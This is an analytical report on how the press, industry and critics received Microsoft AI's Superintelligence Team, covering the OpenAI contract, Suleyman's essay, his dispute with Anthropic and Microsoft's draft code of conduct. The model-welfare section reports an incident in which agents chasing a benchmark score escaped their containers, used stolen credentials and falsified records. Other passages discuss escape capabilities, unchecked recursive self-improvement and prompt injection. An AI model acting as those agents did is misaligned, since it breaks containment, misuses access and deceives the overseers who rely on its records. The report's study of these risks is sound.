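# How the press, industry and critics received Microsoft's superintelligence team

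## What Microsoft announced in November 2025

On 6 November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI (MAI), announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, a research group with the goal of building "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control. MAI is the Microsoft division that at the time ran the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, and built some models of its own. Many Microsoft products relied on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and until the week before the announcement, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had ruled out a project of this kind. Early on, some commentators welcomed the promise of human control, others thought Microsoft was racing while denying that there was a race, and others thought "humanist" was a label for a commercial break with OpenAI.

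Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human performance across all or most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds it. Suleyman (2025) made the same distinction in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, the essay that carried the announcement, but reporters used the terms more loosely. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described both as systems that equal or surpass human intelligence across many disciplines. In Fortune, Goldman and Kahn's *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025) described superintelligence as AI potentially wiser than all of humanity combined.

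Containment means keeping an AI system secured and under control, so that it could not act on harmful aims even if it had them. Alignment means making its aims agree with human interests.

### The contract with OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in $13 billion by the time of the announcement, according to ETCentric's *Microsoft Pursues AI Superintelligence Separate from OpenAI* (2025). Goldman and Kahn reported that Microsoft's old agreement with OpenAI barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them. While those terms applied, Microsoft kept to smaller language models and to models for images and voice.

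The cap was measured in computing operations. Goldman and Kahn gave the unit as FLOPS, which they explained as the number of calculations a model performs per second. That is a speed, but a limit on model size needs a total, which is all the arithmetic used to train a model from start to finish. A thousand chips running for 100 days do as much arithmetic as 10,000 of the same chips running for ten days. The article also refers to cumulative computing power, so the contract presumably measured a total. The article gives no figure for the cap.

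Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also mentions the bar on AGI, and The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* takes its end date from sources who had spoken to the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder, a technology news site, also described two provisions that made the bar more awkward for Microsoft. Under a clause from 2019, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology once OpenAI's board determined that the company had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", wording that the software developer Simon Willison traced back unchanged to at least March 2019. When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second trigger, "sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if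 OpenAI's board judged its AI capable of generating the maximum profits due to investors, which for Microsoft then came to $92 billion. The AI did not have to earn that money, though Microsoft had to approve how it was calculated. Under these terms, Microsoft could lose OpenAI's models just when they became most valuable, after promising not to build a replacement.

OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm, which gave Microsoft some leverage of its own. The two companies reached an agreement on 28 October 2025, nine days before Suleyman's announcement. In the joint statement that OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft backed converting that arm into a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft's stake was roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered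 models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasted only until 2030 or until AGI arrived, whichever came first. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI, alone or with third parties.

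A cap on computing would still apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI. The companies described this cap as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Headlines about a Microsoft "freed" from OpenAI were therefore slightly overstated for models built on OpenAI's technology, though accurate for those Microsoft trained without it. Suleyman called the result a "best-of-both environment", in which his group could pursue superintelligence and keep working closely with OpenAI.

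The two companies changed the terms again in April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft became subject to a total cap and no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress.

### Suleyman's essay

Suleyman began by asking what kind of AI the world wants. Over the past 250 years, he wrote, technology had helped raise life expectancy from 30 to 75 while the population grew from one billion to eight, and further gains would be much harder to achieve without AI. He argued that a superintelligence would be more valuable than any earlier technology, but that it would probably continue improving because it would have an open-ended ability to learn how to learn. People would therefore have to contain and align it constantly and forever, with every laboratory, start-up and government taking part, and deliberate misuse would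 be a further problem. He admitted that no one he had met, including developers, safety researchers and policy experts, had a "reassuring answer" about how to guarantee safety, and he invited rebuttals.

Suleyman's proposed way around the difficulty is humanist superintelligence (HSI), which he defined as extremely advanced AI that would "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally". These systems would be "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", and they would work within limits rather than being unbounded and highly autonomous. The same day, Suleyman (2025) defined HSI more briefly on the team's recruiting page, *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, as "advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". Both definitions describe what the builders intend, and an outsider could not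 use either to decide whether a finished system qualified.

The argument depends heavily on the idea that narrower systems are easier to control, which Suleyman asserted more than he argued for. He wrote that HSI would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" because it would be a series of systems focused on particular domains, and he hoped that limits on domain and autonomy could avoid some of the risks. He was much bolder in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft launches 'superintelligence' team targeting medical diagnosis to start* (2025), where he described specialist models that would pose "virtually no existential risk whatsoever", giving AI that solves battery storage or designs molecules as examples.

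The essay describes three applications. Everyone who wants one would have a cheap AI companion that helps with learning and daily tasks, pushes back when that is in the user's interest, and supports human relationships instead of replacing them. In medicine, Suleyman expected expert-level diagnosis and help with clinical planning within a few years, and cited an experimental diagnostic system that Microsoft had already built. In energy, he predicted cheap and abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040, with AI helping to find new materials, lighter batteries and workable carbon removal, and perhaps to make fusion power workable. He acknowledged that data centres were increasing demand for electricity. The companion fits the definition of HSI least well, because a system that helps anyone to study, plan, work and feel supported is not confined to one domain as a diagnostic tool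 is. It qualifies only because HSI merely "tends" towards the specific.

Suleyman wrote that Microsoft AI would "reject narratives about a race to AGI" as well as "binaries of boom and doom". He put avoiding harm ahead of acceleration, but acknowledged that rivals would not wait. He described a collective action problem in which developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster and operate more freely, so each company has a reason to cut back on precautions that all of them would be better off keeping. He called for companies and governments to coordinate, and presented the essay as a first step because it made Microsoft's intentions public.

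Suleyman did not name a budget. When Reuters asked, he said only that Microsoft planned to invest "a lot of money". He also described no safety test that a system would have to pass before the team released it or trained a larger one. In the essay, he asked how certain developers can be that they will not lose control, and who makes that assessment, but he answered neither question. Nor did he set a threshold at which work would stop. The nearest he came was a remark that, until someone has an answer on containment and alignment, "we need to understand all the avenues facing us", including those that lead away from superintelligence. That remark does not commit the team to pausing its work.

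### The team

Suleyman put himself in charge of the new group and kept his job as head of Microsoft AI. He had co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and later the start-up Inflection AI. He came to Microsoft in March 2024 in a deal that also brought over several Inflection researchers. One of them, Karén Simonyan, was already chief scientist of Microsoft AI and became chief scientist of the Superintelligence Team.

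Most of the initial staff came from inside the division. Simonyan and other senior MAI researchers turned to the new goal, alongside people Microsoft had already hired from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman told Reuters that he would keep recruiting from other leading laboratories, but declined to say whether he would match the $100 million signing bonuses that Meta had offered for its own AI effort that year. He told Axios that he was looking for people with more background in fundamental research. Microsoft calls the team "small but exceptional" on its recruiting page, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, noted that the company had not disclosed how large the team would become. Suleyman also declined to tell Fortune how many AI chips the team had.

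The same recruiting page lists five areas for hiring: pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model, on huge amounts of data), post-training (the later stages that shape its behaviour), multimodal work, infrastructure and products. Safety is not among them. Much alignment work takes place in post-training, so the omission is limited evidence of the group's priorities, but it is still odd for a group whose stated purpose was control.

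The leadership has since changed. GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure elevating former Snap exec* covers a March 2026 reorganisation that gave Copilot to Jacob Andreou and narrowed Suleyman's role to superintelligence and frontier models, the most capable of the day. In August, Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, described Ali Farhadi as the leader of the Superintelligence team. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in December 2026, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, reported his remarks at a Fortune conference.

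### How the news came out

Suleyman spoke to at least five news organisations around the time of the essay. The Fortune article and Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) are both timestamped 9 a.m. Eastern time on 6 November. Albergotti wrote that Suleyman had talked to Semafor "this week", so Microsoft probably briefed reporters in advance and agreed a release time with them. Axios and Reuters published their interviews the same day. The Wall Street Journal also interviewed him, and its article, *Microsoft lays out ambitious AI vision, free from OpenAI* (Herrera, 2025), draws on both the interview and the essay.

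Each interviewer emphasized a different point. Albergotti opened by reporting that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep people in control. Goldman and Kahn focused on what Suleyman called a "self-sufficiency effort", the attempt to build leading models without depending on OpenAI, which he said had been under way for about a year. Suleyman told Reuters that "medical superintelligence" was in sight within two to three years. Herrera reported his objection to treating AI systems as if they had feelings or rights. PYMNTS's *Microsoft AI Chief Outlines OpenAI-Less Roadmap*, a summary of the Journal's interview, quotes him as saying that AI will not experience suffering and that people should not "over-empathize" with it.

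Axios reported two statements by Suleyman that are not in the essay. He expected the team to need "a good year or two" to start producing frontier models. He also said that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next, and that Microsoft was pursuing it and should be. On the same day, Reuters reported that he doubted anyone could control autonomous, self-improving machines. The essay raises the worry about self-improvement but does not mention that Microsoft was working on it.

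On 7 November Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers in many countries, published a shorter version of the argument. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) reused the definition from the recruiting page and repeated that no one yet had reassuring answers on containment or alignment. The article is stricter than the essay about domains but looser about autonomy. In the essay, systems "tend towards" particular domains, while in the article "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence". The essay contrasts HSI with entities that have "high degrees of autonomy", but in the article Suleyman promises to avoid only one with "total autonomy". The Irish magazine Business & Finance reprinted the article almost word for word the following March (*Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, 2026).

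Much of the first coverage therefore rested on Suleyman's account. The Semafor, Fortune, Axios and Reuters articles quote only him on the plan, although Albergotti added his own view and Goldman and Kahn expressed some scepticism. GeekWire worked from the essay, and PYMNTS from the Journal. Reporters could check the new contract terms against the statement of 28 October, but at that stage they had little information beyond what Suleyman had told them about the team's purpose, its methods and how cautious it would be.

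## The promise of human control: praise and objections

Albergotti thought Suleyman's concern about losing control of AI was genuine, since Suleyman had talked about it long before ChatGPT brought the subject to a wide audience. He also saw a business reason for Microsoft to share it. The most powerful models sometimes behave unpredictably, and computer scientists cannot explain why. That matters little where mistakes have minor consequences, but for critical work a company still needs a person to supervise the software, and it has to pay to customise and maintain the model and build guardrails around it. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses and wants AI in Office and Windows that automates complex tasks without this extra labour. Its customers, Albergotti wrote, "would be happy with average intelligence with superhuman reliability".

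If he is right, outsiders have some reason to believe the promise even if they distrust Suleyman, because Microsoft would profit from keeping it. But reliability doesn't guarantee control. A system could do its assigned work almost perfectly for years and still be impossible to stop if its aims ever conflicted with its operators'. The market rewards reliability much more than control, because customers would notice unreliable software at once but might never notice that they lacked control.

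Albergotti also doubted that Microsoft could make its models reliable without losing much capability, because he thought unpredictability was part of what makes current models powerful. Suleyman accepted that control would mean giving up some capability, and told Semafor that accelerating no matter what would be "a crazy suicide mission". Most concretely, he wanted people to be able to control AI in language they understand. Models work internally with vectors, which are long columns of numbers that people cannot read.

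Some AI safety readers also took the essay as sincere. One who shared it online expected others to call it safety-washing (talk of safety used as publicity), but thought Suleyman was honestly trying to think about the future and was startled that Microsoft had published it. A sincere developer can still be wrong about whether a plan will work, so most of the objections below apply even if Suleyman meant what he wrote.

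### Objections to the goal

In October 2025, a month before Microsoft's announcement, hundreds of prominent people, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a ban on building superintelligence. Albergotti mentioned the call and expected the word "superintelligence" alone to cause unease among people who work on AI safety. Suleyman's best reply is that he means something more modest by the word. Someone who fears losing control of AI has little reason to ban a system that designs molecules better than any chemist but can do nothing else. That reply works only if Microsoft keeps to such systems, but in the same essay Suleyman wrote of superintelligence going far beyond human performance "across all conceivable activities".

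AI safety readers also objected that Microsoft has no idea how to stop a very capable system from turning against people. Suleyman had already admitted that he knew of no one with a reassuring answer on safety. But he described humanist superintelligence as AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box" and that always serves human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". He also listed being contained, aligned and safe among the "basics". These are odd things to promise if nobody knows how to guarantee them. His admission, however, was about systems that keep improving themselves without limit, and he was proposing to build limited ones. How well this answers the objection depends on how much easier limited systems are to control.

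Others worried about the AI's welfare. Suleyman called for "a subordinate, controllable AI" and wrote that humans matter more than AI. Some readers feared he would end up denying that people could have any ethical duties towards digital minds, and compared this to factory farming. They also disliked the idea of a companion that was far cleverer than its owner but had no aims apart from the owner's wishes. They thought this arrangement could be horrible for both, even if it never became dangerous.

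Suleyman replies that AI does not suffer, in which case subordination does not harm it. If he is wrong, the mistake would be very large, because he wants to give an AI companion to everyone who would like one. In September 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, he set out his reasons for thinking AI has no experiences.

Accelerationists make the opposite complaint, that caution kills people. Albergotti cited the techno-optimist manifesto of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which holds that any slowing of AI will cause deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The manifesto is not a response to Microsoft, but its argument applies to Suleyman, who calls himself an accelerationist and still accepts a loss of capability.

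The passage Albergotti quoted includes the deaths that faster AI might prevent but not those that uncontrolled AI might cause, so it assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Albergotti's business argument suggests another reply. If hospitals hesitate to use software that behaves unpredictably, a more controllable system could reach patients sooner than a more capable one. Still, if a general system could cure a disease that specialist systems cannot, some people would die because Microsoft held back, and Suleyman did not estimate how many.

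### Are domain-specific systems safer?

Suleyman said specialist models would pose virtually no existential risk, and gave examples that Reuters took as a reference to AlphaFold, DeepMind's models for predicting protein structures.

Suleyman is probably right about models like these. A system that escaped human control would have to do many things well, such as noticing how people supervise it, planning over long periods, deceiving people and breaking into computers. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins can do none of these. Narrowness does little to prevent misuse, since people could still use a model meant for medicines to design a poison, but his claim was only about existential risk.

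The claim is much weaker for a system that is narrow only in the work people give it. In his essay, Suleyman calls MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft AI, a "great directional example" of what he wants. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes how Microsoft tested it. The researchers turned 304 recent cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, all detailed records of patients who were hard to diagnose, into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system starts with the patient's first symptoms, asks questions, orders tests at a notional cost and commits to a diagnosis. The researchers then compared that diagnosis with the published one.

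MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that directs one or more language models through a task. It makes a language model act as a panel of doctors, who can ask a question, request a test or give a diagnosis, and has the model check its costs and reasoning before going on. MAI-DxO improved the score of every model the researchers tested. The best result, 85.5%, came with OpenAI's o3 model. 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain, with five to 20 years of experience, averaged 20% on the cases they completed. MAI-DxO's tests also cost less than the doctors' did.

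The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI. King and Nori defended this as a fair measure of unaided ability, but acknowledged that doctors may use all three in normal practice. They also wrote that MAI-DxO needed testing on common complaints, and that regulators had not approved it for clinical use. Suleyman was less careful in his essay. He wrote that human doctors "max out at about 20%", when 20% was their average. He also put the pass rate of specialists in the low single digits, which is hard to reconcile with 20% as either a maximum or an average.

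The best version of MAI-DxO ran on o3, a general-purpose model, and this matters more for the argument about control. The other models Microsoft tested, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, were general too. King and Nori saw this breadth as a strength, since no single doctor can cover everything in the journal's cases. Only the orchestrator is specific to medicine, because it limits the model to three kinds of move. Restricting a model's moves may well be a good safeguard, but the model keeps all its other abilities, so Microsoft is containing a general system rather than building one that lacks dangerous abilities.

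Suleyman's companion for everyone is even less like a protein model, because it has no single domain. Microsoft could forbid particular actions, but it could hardly limit the companion to three moves without making it useless. Suleyman's statement to Reuters therefore cannot cover the whole programme. Microsoft's later models do not fully fit the statement either. The web page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* advertises specialist models for transcription, images and voice, but also MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model "built for the complex problems that matter most".

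### The dispute with Anthropic

Suleyman had already denied that AI could be wronged, and in 2026 he also argued that worrying about its welfare would make it harder to control. He aimed this at Anthropic, which trains Claude on a long document it calls a constitution. In June he complained on a podcast that Anthropic had turned the constitution into "a place for speculation", according to eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*. eWeek added that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said the company does not know whether its models are conscious and is open to the possibility.

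Suleyman (2026) made the case at length in *A warning about 'model welfare'* on 16 September. Anthropic had written in the constitution that it was unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Suleyman argued that a model trained on such passages will express uncertainty about its own nature, and that people may then mistake its words for evidence of an inner life. He seems right, but the same reasoning applies to a model trained to deny being conscious, so neither model's statements would be much evidence either way. In the passages he quoted, Anthropic also states the uncertainty as its own view and does not base it on anything Claude has said.

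He argued that consciousness probably depends on biology. On this view, it evolved to help organisms stay alive, and language models have no bodies to keep stable and no drive to survive. He acknowledged that the science is not settled and wrote only that consciousness "may" arise solely in living systems. That position is reasonable, but it does not support the flat statement at the start of his essay that AIs are not conscious. If the science is unsettled, whether Claude is conscious also seems somewhat uncertain, although people could disagree about how much weight to give that uncertainty.

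The argument about control applies whether or not AI models have rights, because a model could act on the belief that it has them even if the belief is false. To illustrate the danger, Suleyman described a recent incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise their score on a benchmark, broke out of their containers and reached the live internet. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, used stolen credentials and falsified records of what they had done. He asked readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. In his own account, however, the agents did all this in pursuit of a high score, so the incident is better evidence that AI can escape control without any belief about its welfare than that such beliefs are the main problem.

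Suleyman objected that Anthropic encourages Claude to take on human-like qualities. Anthropic had partly answered this objection eight months earlier in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where it reasoned that Claude learns from human writing and so will probably reason with human concepts anyway, and that encouraging some human-like qualities may be actively desirable. If Anthropic is right, leaving human-like qualities out of training would not produce the tool without them that Suleyman wants. Neither company has shown which approach gives a more controllable model, though experiments could help settle the question.

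Suleyman and Anthropic also disagree about refusal. Anthropic wants Claude to feel free to act as a "conscientious objector" and decline to help even Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reported that Suleyman found the term historically and legally loaded. The article also mentions that Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic, and that in June Suleyman had said Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays Anthropic for models. These commercial interests are a reason to check his arguments carefully, but not to dismiss them. He has not softened his position since, and when asked on another podcast whether Microsoft would ever protect its models' feelings as Anthropic does, he replied, "No. Not while I'm around," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, published on 1 December.

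In November the argument turned to who should make decisions. Axios reported that people inside Anthropic commonly favoured handing some human decisions to superintelligent AI, and that executives at rival companies were pushing back. Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought developers might need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems. An Anthropic spokesperson added that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

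Amodei then accused some AI chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", repeating slogans such as "human control". According to Constantin, Suleyman sided with Amodei against the slogans. That is a little surprising, because "human control" sums up Suleyman's own public case better than any other phrase. The two men agree more than the quarrel suggests, since both say that humans should govern and both accept limits on autonomous AI. They differ mainly over what developers should teach a model about itself.

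### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Microsoft's best defence against the charge of sloganeering is the draft code of conduct it published on 14 September 2026, two days before Suleyman's essay on model welfare. The code is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reported that Suleyman regarded the draft as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. It came out just after Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* recorded. However, Microsoft had been working on the code for five to six months, so it was not a hurried response.

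The draft is much more specific than the 2025 essay. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, summarised its main clauses for businesses that might use the models. The code ranks above the policies of companies that deploy a model, which rank above users' preferences. A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and it must not hide information from human auditors or obscure the record of its actions. Each piece of autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model may not continue past it or restart without new authorisation. Text in files, web pages or messages from other AI systems carries no authority by default. This guards against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read.

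Another clause requires a model to fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. A model that followed these rules would not have falsified its records to get a better benchmark score. The clause also means that Microsoft, like Anthropic, wants its models to refuse some requests. Microsoft's models would refuse because of a written rule, whereas Anthropic also asks Claude to use its own ethical judgement.

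The code supplies part of what the essay lacked. Outsiders could order a model to shut down halfway through a task and count how often it continues. They could also compare its actions with its own record of them. Hennis made a similar point, advising buyers to treat the code as evidence of Microsoft's intentions, not as a control.

The code still places no limit on Microsoft itself. The clauses Hennis described govern how a model behaves, and none sets a score that a model must reach before Microsoft releases it or trains a larger one. The stopping conditions apply to a model's task, not to a research programme. The clauses also do not settle who decides whether control is good enough, a question Suleyman raised in 2025. Microsoft wrote that the code does not replace its internal or external safety processes, so such tests and limits may exist elsewhere, but the code does not commit the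 company to them.

The draft code did not yet constrain Microsoft much in practice. Microsoft called it a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models perform today, and wrote that it was not using the document in training. After six weeks of public consultation, it planned to issue a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. The code also covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not others that the company uses or hosts. MAI-DxO is Suleyman's leading example of humanist superintelligence, but the version that scored 85.5% ran on OpenAI's o3, so the code would not apply to its underlying model.

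The code also relies on a different kind of safety from the one Suleyman first proposed. In 2025 he argued that Microsoft's systems would be easier to control because they would be narrow and have little autonomy. But the code has rules for models that work autonomously, use tools and deal with other AI systems. These rules would matter much less if Microsoft were building only specialist models like AlphaFold. A general agent is safe only if it follows its rules, even when breaking them would help it succeed. Ensuring this is the alignment problem, and Suleyman said in 2025 that nobody had a reassuring answer to it.

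## Can a company reject the AI race and still compete in it?

In his essay, Suleyman rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". The same morning, Goldman and Kahn reported in Fortune that Microsoft was joining the race for superintelligence, and Albergotti opened a Semafor article in almost the same words.

Roth, in the technology news site The Verge's article *Microsoft AI says it'll make superintelligent AI that won't be terrible*, contrasted Suleyman's denial with the new OpenAI contract and predicted that competition between the two companies was "about to get much more intense". Roth also quoted a colleague, Hayden Field, who had noted that Microsoft could now legally use OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI and "attempt to win the race".

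Axios placed Microsoft in "an expensive and crowded race" with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and said a key risk was that Microsoft's approach could cost more or be less efficient than approaches with fewer safeguards. Suleyman conceded that this was "a difficult one to manage". If safeguards are expensive and rivals don't use them, Microsoft has to spend more, fall behind or relax its safeguards.

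Whether Suleyman contradicted himself depends partly on what "race" means. If it means a contest with a finish line and one winner, he can consistently reject it and still compete, because several companies can sell useful AI at once. He apparently kept this view, since the title of a podcast episode he recorded that December, *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), includes "The AGI Race Is Fake." But people who worry about a race usually mean that each developer moves faster than it otherwise would because the others are moving fast, and a company can do that without believing in a finish line.

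### Four interviews in one week

Suleyman gave each outlet a somewhat different mixture of speed and caution.

| Interview | On speed and capability | On limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Microsoft wants superhuman specialist models, not an "infinitely capable generalist" | He doubts that anyone could control autonomous, self-improving machines |
| Axios | "We are accelerationists"; Microsoft is pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI) | Progress "can't be subject to no constraints" |
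| Albergotti, Semafor | He wants to go as fast as possible | Accelerating at all costs would be a "suicide mission"; people will have to give up some capability |
| Goldman and Kahn, Fortune | America and the West should accelerate | Developers must make sure that AI "doesn't harm us" |

Most of these statements are compatible, since a company can move as fast as safety allows and still think that racing is suicidal. In the essay, Suleyman likewise put avoiding harm first "and then accelerating". But nearly any AI company would say that it moves as fast as safety permits, and companies differ mainly in where they set that limit. Suleyman mentioned the loss of some capability as a drawback only to Semafor, and he did not say how much loss Microsoft would accept.

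His answer to Fortune is harder to reconcile with the essay. Goldman and Kahn asked about David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI and crypto "czar", who wanted faster development and less regulation. "David's totally right, we should accelerate," Suleyman replied, calling it critical for America and the West. He added that developers should also understand risks such as social manipulation and systems that act outside human intent. The most natural reading is that the West needs to move fast because someone else might get there first. Axios noted that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said the day before that China was on track to win the AI race. Suleyman may have meant that countries should compete to put useful AI to work, which is different from racing to AGI, but he did not draw that distinction.

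The limit he gave Fortune is also stricter than it sounds. He said developers should go as fast as possible "within the constraints of making sure it doesn't harm us", but in the essay he had admitted that he knew of no way to make sure of this for a system that keeps improving itself. If nobody knows how, his limit rules out developing that kind of system. It still allows the specialist models he described to Reuters, whose risks he considered negligible. These statements are consistent if he meant that developers should move quickly on narrow systems and avoid open-ended ones. His remark to Axios about self-improvement is harder to reconcile with that position.

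### Recursive self-improvement

Suleyman told Axios, "We are also pursuing RSI, and we should." Another article that week, *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, lists self-improvement among the things humanist superintelligence cannot have. It attributes this rule to Suleyman's Semafor interview, but Albergotti's article contains no such list. If Suleyman did state the rule, Microsoft was working towards an ability he had ruled out for the finished system.

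The statements can still be consistent, because recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of practices. In the mild form, researchers use a model to write training code or suggest experiments, then choose which results go into the next model, which helps them a little more. In the extreme form, an AI system chooses the changes, trains and tests its successor, and hands the work over to it without human approval. The doubts he expressed to Reuters were about machines that were both autonomous and self-improving, so he could pursue the mild form and reject the extreme one. The National (2025) reported in late December on the challenge of limiting AI's ability to improve itself, which also suggests restriction more than a ban.

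This reading works only if Microsoft decides where along the range to stop. It would have to settle which changes need a person's approval, what tests a model must pass before it helps build the next one, and what result would end the process. Suleyman specified none of this in the four interviews or the essay. Axios cited one example of what he found difficult, which was deciding when and how to let AI systems learn on their own.

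Human approval may also be a weak limit. If a model proposes more changes than researchers can understand, they may keep approving them because the scores go up, and the process becomes autonomous in practice. Competition would make this worse because checks take time, and a rival that skips them gains a little in each round, which speeds up the next. A company that pursues self-improvement while rejecting the race therefore needs a firm stopping rule more than other companies do.

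### Roetzer's argument

Paul Roetzer, who runs the Marketing AI Institute, wanted Suleyman to succeed but doubted that he could. The institute's article *Microsoft’s “Humanist” AI vs. Elon Musk’s “Inevitable” AI* quotes his podcast, where he called humanist superintelligence "the most aligned position I personally would have on AI development". He wanted a reasonable middle ground between letting AI take over and stopping everything. According to the article, Microsoft was arguably the first major laboratory to say publicly that it would hold back capabilities to preserve human control.

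Roetzer expected that this willingness would eventually clash with what Microsoft "has to do to justify their investment in AI". Microsoft has a duty to its shareholders and has spent heavily. If Meta, OpenAI, Google and others keep developing and selling unbounded systems, a company that limits its own systems will face great pressure to drop the limits. Suleyman's sincerity doesn't help much, because he does not control Microsoft. "I just don't know that Mustafa realizes this vision at Microsoft," Roetzer said.

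The article contrasts Suleyman with Elon Musk, who had recently told a Tesla shareholder meeting that AI would be in charge in the long run and that "we just need to make sure that the AI is friendly". Musk was not replying to Microsoft, but the contrast is useful because his approach depends entirely on alignment. If an AI in charge turned out to be unfriendly, nobody could overrule it. Suleyman wants containment as well as alignment.

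Roetzer's argument is persuasive about the pressure but less so about its source. American law gives directors wide discretion over strategy, so their duty to shareholders would hardly compel them to build unbounded AI. A falling share price or a new chief executive is more likely to push Microsoft to do so. A more cautious Microsoft would not necessarily lose customers, either. Albergotti thought businesses would prefer reliable software, and Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 used Microsoft's products and that it had earned their trust by being careful. Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, so it could hold back its own research for years and still sell leading AI, although its caution would not make OpenAI's models safer.

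Suleyman had described nearly the same problem in his essay, where he wrote about collective action. He and Roetzer disagree mainly about what one company can do in the meantime. Suleyman offered openness as a start, but publishing good intentions doesn't change what a rival gains by going faster. To change that, companies need an agreement and a way to check that the others are keeping it.

By September 2026 Suleyman was more specific. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) quoted him as saying that coordination "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". The remark came two days after Amodei set out a plan to slow AI development and give independent evaluators permanent access inside Anthropic. Suleyman said that laboratories had suggested such evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral third party, agree on how evaluation would work, set a starting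 date and settle the details with regulators. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

Disclosure would help, because a company has less reason to hurry if it can see that its rivals are not secretly ahead. But Suleyman declined to tell Herrera whether Microsoft was involved in any forthcoming safety pact. AI executives had also suggested that a joint slowdown would need the government's consent to avoid breaking antitrust law. That consent looked unlikely, because President Trump had just called AI doomsday scenarios exaggerated.

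### Later promises

In November 2025, about a week after announcing a superintelligence team, Suleyman called superintelligence an "anti-goal" on the Silicon Valley Girl podcast (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). The remark seems to contradict the announcement unless he meant only unlimited superintelligence. In December he told Bloomberg that the industry uses the word for a system that can learn any new task and do every task better than all humans combined, and that he preferred a humanist version "always in our corner".

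Suleyman made his clearest commitment in the same interview, saying that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us" until it could prove the system would remain safe. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reported this as a pledge to halt such work. The interviewer, Mishal Husain, then asked whether Microsoft would withhold a superintelligence tool until Suleyman was confident people could control it. He said it would, and called containment and alignment "red lines".

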